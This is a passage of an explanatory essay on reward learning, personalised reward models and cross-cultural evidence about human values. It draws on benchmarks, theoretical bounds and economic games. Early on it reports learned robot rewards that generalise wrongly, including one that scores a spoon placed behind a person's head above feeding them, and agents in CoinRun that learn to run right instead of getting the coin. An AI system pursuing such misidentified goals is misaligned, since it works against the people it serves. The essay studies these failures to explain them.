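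| Route | Quiet minutes | Waterside minutes | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0, 1) | Score with (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Street | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Back Lane | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Only the first set of weights gives people the quiet route. A learning method that favours small weights would produce the even split, which leads to Harbour Street. Data can solve this problem, unlike the one with the burial ground. If one resident reliably chooses Back Lane over Harbour Street, that rules out the other two sets of weights.

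Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that learned rewards can fail badly even when the inputs contain everything needed to work out the true reward. They trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

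| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Success in the feeding task depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where that distance rises and falls with the signed difference in position. The learned reward used the signed difference, which keeps changing in the same direction as the spoon passes the mouth. It therefore scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than one that delivered the food.

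The problem did not show up in the accuracy figures because the test comparisons came from the same kind of examples as the training ones. Optimisation then led the robot to the behaviour that the learned reward scored highest, which was outside the range of those examples. The robot's own behaviour therefore separated the two properties, though a new task can also separate them directly.

Tien and colleagues also removed inputs that had nothing to do with the true reward. In the reaching task, the more of these they left in, the worse the robot did. Listing every property that might matter someday can therefore hurt performance, because each extra feature could happen to correlate with the valued one.

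Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. To see which property the agents had learned to pursue, they then offered pairs of objects that the agents had never had to choose between. The agents mostly followed shape rather than colour, though the reward favoured neither.

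Training history also mattered. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a second object that shared a feature with the first, the agent relied more on the shared feature and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the two objects could substantially change the agent's final preferences. The outcome is fairly predictable, but it depends on the network and the training order, which have little to do with what the designer wanted.

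### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the same situation for language models in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to be in family medicine. An assistant could learn either that the patient values a say in treatment or that the patient likes family medicine. The two would lead to different recommendations once the patient needs a specialist.

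The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose by pairing deep values, such as justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, with surface preferences about style, such as formal or informal address. Human raters checked that people regard the surface preferences as shallow. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, for example, the harmless and formal option to the just and informal one. The test question swaps the pairing, so the model has to predict whether the user would choose the harmless and informal option or the just and formal one. The score is the share of predictions that follow the deep value, and guessing gives 0.50.

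Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models and collected 104,725 usable answers. They also tried asking the models to reason step by step and telling them explicitly to go by the deep value.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Standard prompt | Told to follow the deep value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
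| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The average rate with the standard prompt was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall. The rate varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 0.51 for tradition. It hardly changed with the number of examples, which makes sense if the value and the style coincide in every choice, because more examples then do nothing to separate them.

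A rate of 0.30 doesn't mean the other 70% of predictions were errors. Someone who has picked the formal option 40 times may simply like formality, and the examples can't rule that out. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the deep value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that a perfect coincidence is a worst case. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

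The average in the last column was only 0.33, which is harder to attribute to ambiguity because the instructions there made clear what to follow. The models did well on a separate check in which the researchers told them which values the options embodied. They seem to recognise these values when someone names them, but struggle to infer them from a person's choices. In the terms used for the robot, that is a failure of learnability rather than representation.

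The benchmark tested models by giving them examples in a prompt, without training them on the choices. No results for newer models were found as of October 2026, so it is unclear whether they do better.

### Values that move together

Changing only the weights is most useful if a designer can change one without disturbing the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained copies of four models, each copy on a single value from the document in which Anthropic, an AI company, describes how its models should behave. They then measured how each copy's behaviour had shifted on 66 values.

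The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether the values moved together in training, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the values raised the correlation to 0.45, against a ceiling of 0.89 for predictions of this kind. So a designer who increases "empathy" is probably changing other behaviours too, and can tell little from the word about which ones.

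### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Recent tests of reward models outside their training tasks give mixed results. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a reward model by combining specialists from three domains, then tested it on chat and writing. It judged 61.0% of the chat items correctly, up from 59.4% before this training. On one creative-writing test it scored 5.3 points higher than a model trained on all the domains at once, and on another it scored 2.8 points lower.

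*OpenReward* (2025) claims larger gains over its rivals on unfamiliar benchmarks and attributes them partly to the model's ability to look up outside evidence. If that explanation is right, the model did better partly because it could get new information about the answers it was judging.

In a simpler case from robotics, *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a reward model on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one. With a hand-written feature for how far the drawer is open, the new task would only require changing the sign of that feature's weight. The paper's model works from camera images and a written instruction, and has to learn that relationship from a small dataset, which the paper calls challenging.

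The language-model figures also measure only a reward model's accuracy on existing answers. Tien and colleagues' reward functions scored above 90% on that kind of test, but the robots trained on them still failed.

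## New people with the same features

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns an average. Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A single model can always give the first answer, which displeases 49% of users, or alternate, which displeases everyone about half the time. Barreto and colleagues use this example in their 2025 paper on language models to argue for features that everyone shares and separate weights for each person.

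### How a newcomer gets weights

Their reward-feature model applies the same linear form to a response and its prompt, with weights w_h for person h. The researchers start from the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B and replace its last layer with d outputs, one per feature. Each training comparison includes an anonymous code for the rater who made it. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the network and all the raters' weights together, without anyone having to name a feature or explain a choice.

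The researchers have to choose d carefully. If it's too small, the features can't express the raters' preferences, but if it's too large, the network can learn what amounts to a separate model for each rater, which is no use for a new person.

When the features are frozen, fitting a newcomer's weights is ordinary logistic regression. The input is the difference in features between two responses, and the label is the newcomer's choice. Suppose the features are length and warmth, response A has values (0.8, 0.1) and response B has (0.2, 0.5). The difference is (0.6, −0.4). Weights of (1, 2) give A a 45% chance of being chosen, and weights of (2, 1) give it 69%. If the newcomer picks A, the fit moves towards the second set. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. An agent with stored successor features could use the new weights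 straight away.

### More raters or more labels

Barreto and colleagues also work out how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population of users. They measure error with a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a model chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

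m is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only V_within is divided by n, so extra labels from the same raters average out their individual noise but provide no information about people who weren't asked.

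For example, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and 95% confidence, which makes g = ln 40, or about 3.69. With 100 raters giving 100 labels each, the variance term is 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104. The square root comes to about 9.1, and (3.7 + 9.1)/300 is about 0.043. Other ways of collecting the labels give:

| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
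| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

Collecting the same 10,000 labels from 10,000 people instead of 100 makes the bound about seven times smaller. Collecting unlimited labels from the original 100 raters barely changes it. A second theorem covers the model that training picks. Its bound has an extra term for the number of meaningfully different models training could have picked, but adding raters still helps more than collecting more labels from each one.

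The bound limits the gap between two losses but not the losses themselves. A model that lacks an important feature can do equally badly on the raters and on everyone else, leaving no gap.

It also assumes that the raters and the future users come from the same population. Suppose a new group makes up a share q of future users but none of the raters. The future loss is then (1 − q)L_old + qL_new, so the gap can grow to

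bound + q × |L_new − L_old|.

If q is 10% and the loss is 0.3 higher for the new group, the extra term is 0.03. That is about five times the bound for 10,000 raters, and recruiting more raters from the old population does not reduce it. For members of the new group, the loss is higher by the full 0.3.

A small group can also be missing from the raters by chance. If it makes up 2% of the population, 100 randomly chosen raters will include none of its members about 13% of the time. Even if they include one or two, training may not produce a feature for the group. Barreto and colleagues want the features to capture what the raters have in common, because such features are most likely to suit a newcomer. That is sensible for most newcomers, but not for members of the small group.

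### Thirteen likes and dislikes

The researchers tested the model with simulated users so that they would know what each user wanted. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, how often neighbouring words alliterate, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each property, which gives 8,192 possible users. The reward-feature model had to learn its own features, usually 32 of them, from the choices of 60 simulated raters on about 61,000 pairs of responses, without being given the 13 properties.

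The researchers then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 users who had taken no part in training:

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single model for everyone scored 62.6%. Personal weights did worse than this with five comparisons and clearly better with ten. Most of the improvement came by 30 comparisons, although the score at that point has a wide margin of error (about eight points either way).

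Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both now old models, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the models didn't use the examples and instead applied their default standard for a good answer, which has little to do with alliteration.

A more informative comparison used features from a model trained on the same data without labels showing which rater made each choice. The researchers froze those features and fitted new weights for each newcomer. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as with no personal weights. They conclude that features learned from pooled data can't capture how people differ. This is plausible, since a property that half the raters like and half dislike tends to cancel out in the pool. But the pooled model had 1,024 features, and it's hard to fit that many weights from ten comparisons, which may explain some of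 the failure.

The newcomers in this test all had new combinations of familiar tastes. Each simulated rater had a 70% chance of liking a given property, so the chance that all 60 liked it is less than one in a billion. Training therefore included both people who liked each property and people who didn't. The researchers varied how often the training raters liked each property while keeping the newcomers the same, and the mismatch hurt the single model much more than the reward-feature model. But they didn't add a newcomer who cared about a fourteenth property, such as rhyme. The experiment shows that a newcomer's weights can be learned quickly when the newcomer shares the training raters' features, which was true of every newcomer by design.

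Barreto and colleagues relaxed that assumption by using existing reward models as the users. Each model learned from human choices, so it stands in for the average opinion of some group of people. The researchers took eight public reward models for one dataset and ten for another, trained on all but one, and fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the single model in most cases. This is closer to a test on a new group, but each "group" is whoever supplied the data for that model. The models also agreed so often that the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority.

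### Factor models on real people

Two large datasets record which person made each choice. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations are about contested values. Community Alignment covers about 15,000 people in five countries.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also scores responses with shared features and personal weights, but the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Bose, Xiong and colleagues tested it on PRISM, dividing 1,286 participants at random into people the model trained on and people it hadn't seen. With fewer than four comparisons per newcomer on average, LoRe predicted 71.0% of the newcomers' choices, against 61.0% for a single model. It did just as well on newcomers as on the people it had trained on.

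The 71% figure is now in doubt. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code that Bose and colleagues released. It stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and a model could tell them apart by punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe starts from. They say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates the bug affected the published accuracies. It isn't clear how much it contributed to the 71%, since the released code gave a much higher number.

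Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, ran LoRe again with a smaller language model, alongside a method of their own that estimates a newcomer's weights partly from patterns across other users. The table gives accuracy on people who took no part in training:

| Data | One model for all | LoRe | Lee and colleagues' method |
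|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

The simulated users in PersonalLLM are weighted mixtures of ten reward models, so shared features with personal weights describe them by construction. The gain is 4.6 points for these users but 2.0 and 1.4 points for real people, where results vary by up to about a point between training runs.

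Some of that small gain may come from the method's new training loss rather than from personal weights. When Lee and colleagues put the usual loss back, overall accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below that of the single model. Their ablations don't include a version that keeps the new loss but gives everyone the same weights.

Personal weights can also make a model perform worse. PReF, another factor model, scored 94.4% on the simulated users it had trained on but only 81.1% on new ones, more than nine points below the single model.

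### Taking the personal weights away

Eldagla and colleagues built their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to measure what the personal weights contribute. It splits each person's weights into two parts:

w_h = w̄ + δ_h

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_h is person h's difference from it. After fitting both, the researchers set every δ_h to zero and measure how much accuracy changes.

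The Community Alignment test used 200 English-speaking participants with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model predicted about 67% of unseen choices, three points more than the reward model it started from. Setting the personal parts to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007, with a spread of ±0.0019, so the whole improvement came from weights that everyone shared.

The researchers checked whether their own settings explained the result. Removing the training penalty on large personal parts didn't help, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. They also fitted the shared part on 140 people and learned personal parts for the other 60. With five comparisons from each newcomer, adding the personal parts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared part alone. With 50 comparisons, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. On PRISM, a person's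 own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another participant picked at random.

A null result like this could mean the method doesn't work, so the researchers tested whether it could recover differences they had created. In one test, 60 invented users had opposing tastes in the same pool of responses. A user's own weights outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points on average. In a second test, they altered the numerical representations of PRISM's real responses so that two groups of users wanted opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person.

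The tests with invented users also showed that the number of features an agent needs depends partly on whether its weights can be negative. If one person likes a property and another dislikes it, a model with a single feature needs a positive weight for the first person and a negative weight for the second. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, and it scored 51% with one feature, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89%. LoRe needed two features to match that score, presumably one for the property and one for its opposite.

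### Why personal weights didn't help

The participants may mostly want the same things from a language model, which would fit the result. But the shared weights still get about a third of the choices on Community Alignment wrong, and a good shared model should do better if people agreed with each other and chose consistently. Either people are inconsistent, or they differ in ways the model can't capture.

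Noise and lack of data are a better explanation for the PRISM result than for the Community Alignment result, because PRISM has a median of only 15 comparisons per person. The planted differences show that 15 can be enough, but only for a strong preference. The planted difference was half as long as the typical difference between two responses, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If real differences were spread evenly over those dimensions, their length along a typical direction would be about 1/64 of the total, and the planted difference would be about 32 times that size. Eldagla and colleagues tested no weaker preference except zero, and they accept that they could have missed weaker preferences or ones that the data encode differently.

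Another problem with PRISM is that participants rated responses in their own conversations, so two people presumably seldom judged the same pair. That makes it hard to tell whether their ratings differ because of their tastes or because of what they talked about.

The frozen features may also miss what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues took representations from an existing reward model that doesn't distinguish between users, and learned only weighted sums of them. Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights added nothing in a similar setup, even though they knew their simulated users differed. The planted differences can't rule this out, because the researchers planted them inside the same frozen representations, so recovering them shows that the method finds differences the features can express. If two people disagree about something the features don't register, their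 disagreement looks like noise, as the newcomers' objection to Orchard Lane did.

If the features are the problem, letting them change should help. Lee and colleagues retrained their whole language model on the comparisons, but gained only 1.4 points on newcomers in PRISM. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each person a small adjustment inside the network, so that the features themselves can differ between people. Part of the adjustment is common to everyone, which reduces the data it needs. On the Reddit summaries it reached 74.65%, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. The gain is real but modest, and people may not disagree much about what makes a good summary of a Reddit post.

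Frozen features are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for these tasks. To separate the possibilities, researchers could ask many people about the same pairs, then ask each of them again a few weeks later. If people repeated their own answers 90% of the time but agreed with each other only 65% of the time, their preferences would clearly differ, and a model that couldn't predict those differences would be missing something. If they repeated their own answers only 67% of the time, no set of features would help much.

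### Guessing from similar people

With very little data from a newcomer, a model can fill in the gaps from people who resemble them. Take the delivery robot from earlier, and suppose its operators know that half of all residents have cautious weights and half have hurried ones. A newcomer chooses the canal path over Market Street. Cautious residents make that choice about 88% of the time and hurried ones about 27% of the time, so the chance that the newcomer is cautious rises from 50% to

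0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 77%.

A second choice of the same kind raises it to about 91%. The robot can then predict the newcomer's choices on routes they've never seen.

Lee and colleagues' method is similar but uses several learned types instead of two. It represents a newcomer as a range of possible positions among the types, and the range narrows as comparisons come in. The newcomer's weights depend on how close that range is to each type. On PRISM, the method's lead over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison.

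People seem to make the same kind of inference. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 British adults played an online game in which they collected coloured gems. They knew what the first few gems were worth to them, and watched two computer-controlled agents collect gems according to different values. When they later had to choose between gems of unknown value, 50 of 72 players followed the agent whose values matched their own, and 55 did so in the next round.

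The other 78 players had a harder problem, because they had no direct evidence that either agent they could copy shared their values. They first watched two new agents, each of which made the same choices as one of the original agents on a second set of gems. Then the original agents disappeared, and the players had to choose between unknown gems with only the new agents to copy. Still, 52 of the 78 followed the one that had behaved like their earlier match. In the last round only 41 did, no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues think some players were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. Only 16 of the 78 described the intended strategy when asked to explain their choices. So there is fairly weak evidence that people can use a familiar agent to judge a new one, but quite strong evidence that they copy someone who has shared their tastes before.

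The inference works if people who agree about some things also agree about others, but that is a risky assumption for a new group. A newcomer from the community with the burial ground might choose the canal path twice, and the robot would conclude with 91% confidence that they are an ordinary cautious resident. It would then treat Hill Road and Orchard Lane as equally good. More choices between routes that avoid the field would only increase its confidence, because those choices don't show what the newcomer cares about most.

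### Leaving out a whole group

The newcomers in most of these experiments come from the same pool as the raters. Bose and colleagues divided the PRISM participants at random, so a newcomer will often come from the same country as someone the model trained on. Eldagla and colleagues used 140 of their 200 participants as raters and the other 60 as newcomers. A stricter test would leave everyone from one country, or everyone who holds a particular belief, out of training and then check whether new weights are enough for them.

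Eldagla and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer. They fitted shared weights to PRISM and used them to predict choices in Community Alignment. These weights were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model. Weights fitted to Community Alignment itself, using the same frozen features, were right 70.5% of the time. So the features could represent much of what the second population wanted, but the weights fitted to the first population predicted the second's choices poorly.

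This is probably the best evidence here that changing only the weights can serve a new population on average. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in how the choices were collected, so the people may account for only part of the 10.7-point difference. Refitting the weights also took roughly 27,000 comparisons by 200 people, far more than a handful of answers.

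## Whether human groups differ in weights, in features or in how features combine

New weights are enough for a new group only if its members care about the same things as everyone else, but to different degrees. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long argued about whether human groups differ only in this way, and their views fit three hypotheses.

The weights-only hypothesis is that all groups judge by the same features but weight them differently. The features hypothesis is that some groups also care about properties that other groups ignore. The combination hypothesis is that a feature's weight depends on which other features are present, and groups can differ in this dependence even if they use the same features.

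The delivery robot can show the difference. Suppose people in a new neighbourhood like the robot to pass close enough to greet them, except when they are praying outdoors. They score its behaviour like this:

| | Nobody is praying | People are praying |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps its distance | 0 | 0 |
| Robot passes close | 1 | −2 |

In a weighted sum, passing close has to add the same amount in both columns. Here it adds 1 in one column and subtracts 2 in the other, so no weights fit. A function would fit if it let the effect of passing close depend on prayer. But if the robot had no feature for prayer, its inputs would be the same in both columns, and no function of them could fit both.

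Each hypothesis therefore makes a different prediction about an agent that refits its weights for a new group:

| Hypothesis | Errors left after refitting | What would remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Only those due to people's own inconsistency | Nothing |
| Combination | Systematic errors between outcomes with different features | A function that combines the features |
| Features | Systematic errors between outcomes with the same features | A new feature |

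Real groups could differ in all three ways at once.

### Values found in most societies

A lot of the evidence for shared features comes from questionnaires. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) distinguished ten types of value, such as security, achievement and tradition, by the goals behind them. He also proposed a structure in which some types are easy to pursue together and others conflict. He summarised evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries. Individuals differed substantially in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societies had a similar order.

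If that is right, moving to a new country may change an agent's weights less than moving from one person to the next. The cooking game fits this pattern, since the sharing rates of Oliveira and colleagues' two groups overlapped a lot. However, questionnaire respondents could only rank values that researchers had already listed. Those values are also very broad, so a robot couldn't work out which field to avoid just from the fact that someone puts tradition first.

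Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' written accounts instead of questionnaires. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and it predicts that seven kinds of behaviour count as good in every culture. They took 60 societies, each with at least 1,200 pages of description, from a sample designed to represent humanity as widely as possible. In 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, they found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, of which 961 were positive.

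| Behaviour | Societies with a positive judgement, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

Most of the blanks are due to missing information. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven values recorded (a correlation of 0.43). The figure for dividing resources is low partly because Curry and colleagues left out general praise for sharing, since they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with family, friends or strangers.

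The one negative judgement concerns the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one account, they admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk value respect for property. Curry and colleagues conclude that in this case one value outweighed another, which a weighted sum can represent.

The study gives better evidence that societies share features than it gives about how they weight them, because its sources let the researchers record only whether a society held a value, not how strongly. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the opposite, and that the duty to take revenge overrode group solidarity in some places and gave way to it in others. Both would be differences in weights, but the researchers did not measure them.

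The seven behaviours are also quite abstract. "Helping one's group" includes adopting local conventions, and "respecting superiors" includes using the right forms of address. Every society could approve of both even if no two had the same conventions. Respect for property was nearly universal, but who could own what varied considerably, including whether people could own other people. These behaviours are like the robot's feature "distance from whatever these residents want it to avoid". The label is the same everywhere, but someone has to find out what it refers to in each place.

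The study also doesn't show that the list is complete. Curry and colleagues searched for seven behaviours and came across others that they didn't code, including chastity, hospitality, hard work, and what gods, spirits and ancestors expect. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people everywhere moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. The burial ground on Orchard Lane would be an example. A robot with all seven features would still treat the two routes as equal unless someone told it that the field counts as the newcomers' property.

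### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of how people in different countries weigh a fixed list of features. Visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

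For each factor, the researchers measured how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. The chance was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

They then described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine numbers and grouped similar countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, none of six characteristics, including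 sex, income and religiosity, split people into groups with opposite preferences on any factor.

These results support the weights-only hypothesis less strongly than they appear to, because the design left little room for any other result. The study described each country's morality with nine numbers, so it could only find differences in those numbers. A survey with preset dimensions can't reveal a dimension it left out. For example, the researchers didn't vary whether the respondent was related to the people in danger, because their earlier work had found no strong effect of this. They also made every outcome certain.

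The experiment's nine factors may have left out an important dimension. The researchers added a few characters who didn't belong to any of the factors, including criminals, only to make the dilemmas less repetitive. People spared criminals less often than dogs, so criminality was one of the more important properties in the experiment.

Averaging can also hide how factors combine. Suppose a factor raises a character's chance of survival by 30 percentage points in half of the dilemmas and lowers it by 30 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, the same as if nobody cared about it. Each dilemma varied several factors at once, so researchers could look for such patterns in the raw data, but not in the nine averages alone.

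The respondents chose to take part and were probably more interested in technology than most people. Still, respondents from countries culturally further from the United States tended to give answers further from the American ones (a correlation of 0.49), so the differences probably don't come only from who visited the site.

### Games where money wasn't everything

Economic games are a better way to find missing features, because the researchers don't tell players what to care about. The obvious features are the payoffs, or how much money each player ends up with. If choices differ when the payoffs are the same, they must depend on something besides the payoffs.

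Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran such games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum worth a day's wages or more. The other player accepts or refuses the offer, and if they refuse, neither player gets anything. The players were anonymous and played once. Average offers are usually 40% to 45% among students, but ranged from 26% to 58% across the small-scale societies.

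Weights on the two payoffs can account for much of what responders did. Suppose a responder values their own money at 1 per unit and the proposer's at b. If the offer is a share s of the pot, accepting it is worth

s + b(1 − s),

and refusing it is worth 0. With b = −0.5, the responder refuses anything below a third. That is roughly how the Hadza of Tanzania behaved, who refused 9 of 21 offers of 20% or less. With b = 0, the responder accepts everything, as the Tsimane of Bolivia did with 70 offers out of 70.

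A weight b on the proposer's share doesn't explain the refusals of the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. A responder would refuse 70% of the pot only if b were below −2.3, and would then refuse every smaller offer too. But the Au accepted 22 of 30 offers and the Gnau 15 of 25.

Adding the gap between the two payoffs as a third feature can fit the refusals, but only with an implausibly large weight. Someone who refuses an offer of 60% because they dislike being ahead by 20% must care over three times as much about the gap as about their own money. Such a person would throw away money whenever they were richer than a neighbour. The usual, much simpler explanation is that in that part of New Guinea, accepting a large gift you didn't ask for puts you in the giver's debt, and the giver can call it in at an inconvenient time. A list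 of features that includes only payoffs leaves out this obligation.

An anonymous stranger in a one-off game can't collect a debt, so the players' concern about debt must have come from outside the game. Henrich and colleagues conclude that in many of the societies, people's play reflected how they dealt with one another in everyday life. Group differences in market trade and in the gains from cooperation explained a substantial part of the variation in play. Individual differences such as age and wealth didn't consistently explain it.

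The offers are harder to interpret than the refusals because they depend on beliefs as well as values. A proposer who offers half may be generous or may expect a lower offer to be refused. Henrich and colleagues used the actual refusals to estimate which offer would have earned the proposer the most, and the average offer was higher in every group they could check. So fear of refusal does not fully explain the offers, although proposers who dislike risk might also offer more than the estimate.

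### One sentence about a gift

A cleaner test keeps the payoffs the same and changes something else. Cronk (2007) did this in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, with 50 pairs of Maasai men in Kenya. Each man received 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give some of his money to the second, the experimenter tripled the gift, and the second player could return as much as he liked.

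In half of the games, the instructions included one more sentence saying that this was an *osotua* game. The word literally means "umbilical cord" and refers to a lasting relationship in which people ask for what they need and give what the other needs, but no more. These gifts aren't loans, and partners don't keep accounts.

| | No extra sentence | "This is an osotua game" |
|---|---|---|
| Share given by the first player | 38.0% | 30.8% |
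| Share returned by the second player | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Return the first player expected | 90 shillings | 64 shillings |

Both players gave less under the osotua framing. A reward function over payoffs alone can't represent this difference, because every possible transfer leads to the same payoffs in both versions. The second player's choice is more informative than the first's because he moves last and can't be basing it on what he expects the other man to do next. A payoff-only list of features omits the kind of relationship the gift belongs to.

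The framing may also have changed how one feature counts. In osotua games, the more the first player gave, the smaller the share the second player returned, but ordinary games had no significant association between the two. This makes sense if a large gift suggests that the giver doesn't need anything, since osotua is based on need. It would then be an example of the combination hypothesis, because the effect of the gift's size would depend on the relationship between the players.

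The evidence is fairly thin, though. There were only 25 games of each kind, and some of the differences were significant only on one-sided tests. A slope that is significant in only one condition doesn't establish that the two slopes differ. Cronk also gave the extra sentence to whoever arrived later, a method he considered essentially random. And because the experiment compares two situations within a single culture, it shows that Maasai players use a feature that payoffs don't capture, but not that other groups lack it, and most people presumably treat a gift from a friend differently from a loan.

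### One feature that should have been two

A list can also lack a feature because it combines two properties into one. In psychology, moral foundations theory originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire that measured them worked less well outside Western samples. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations and divided fairness into equality and proportionality.

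Suppose two people pick ten crates of apples between them and each gets paid for five. The pay is equal whether they picked five crates each or one picked eight and the other two, but someone who cares about proportionality will object to the second case. A feature list that covers only payoffs can't distinguish the two cases because it omits who did the work. A single fairness score has a similar problem if it rates equal and proportional splits as equally fair, because no weight on that score can favour either split.

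Even the revised questionnaire may not cover every feature. Curry and colleagues had criticised the original five foundations for leaving out family, reciprocity, bravery and property, and they doubted that purity belonged on a list based on cooperation. There are now lists of six, seven and ten universal values, each supported by cross-cultural data. They only partly overlap, so a designer should be wary of treating any one of them as complete.

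### Considerations that change direction

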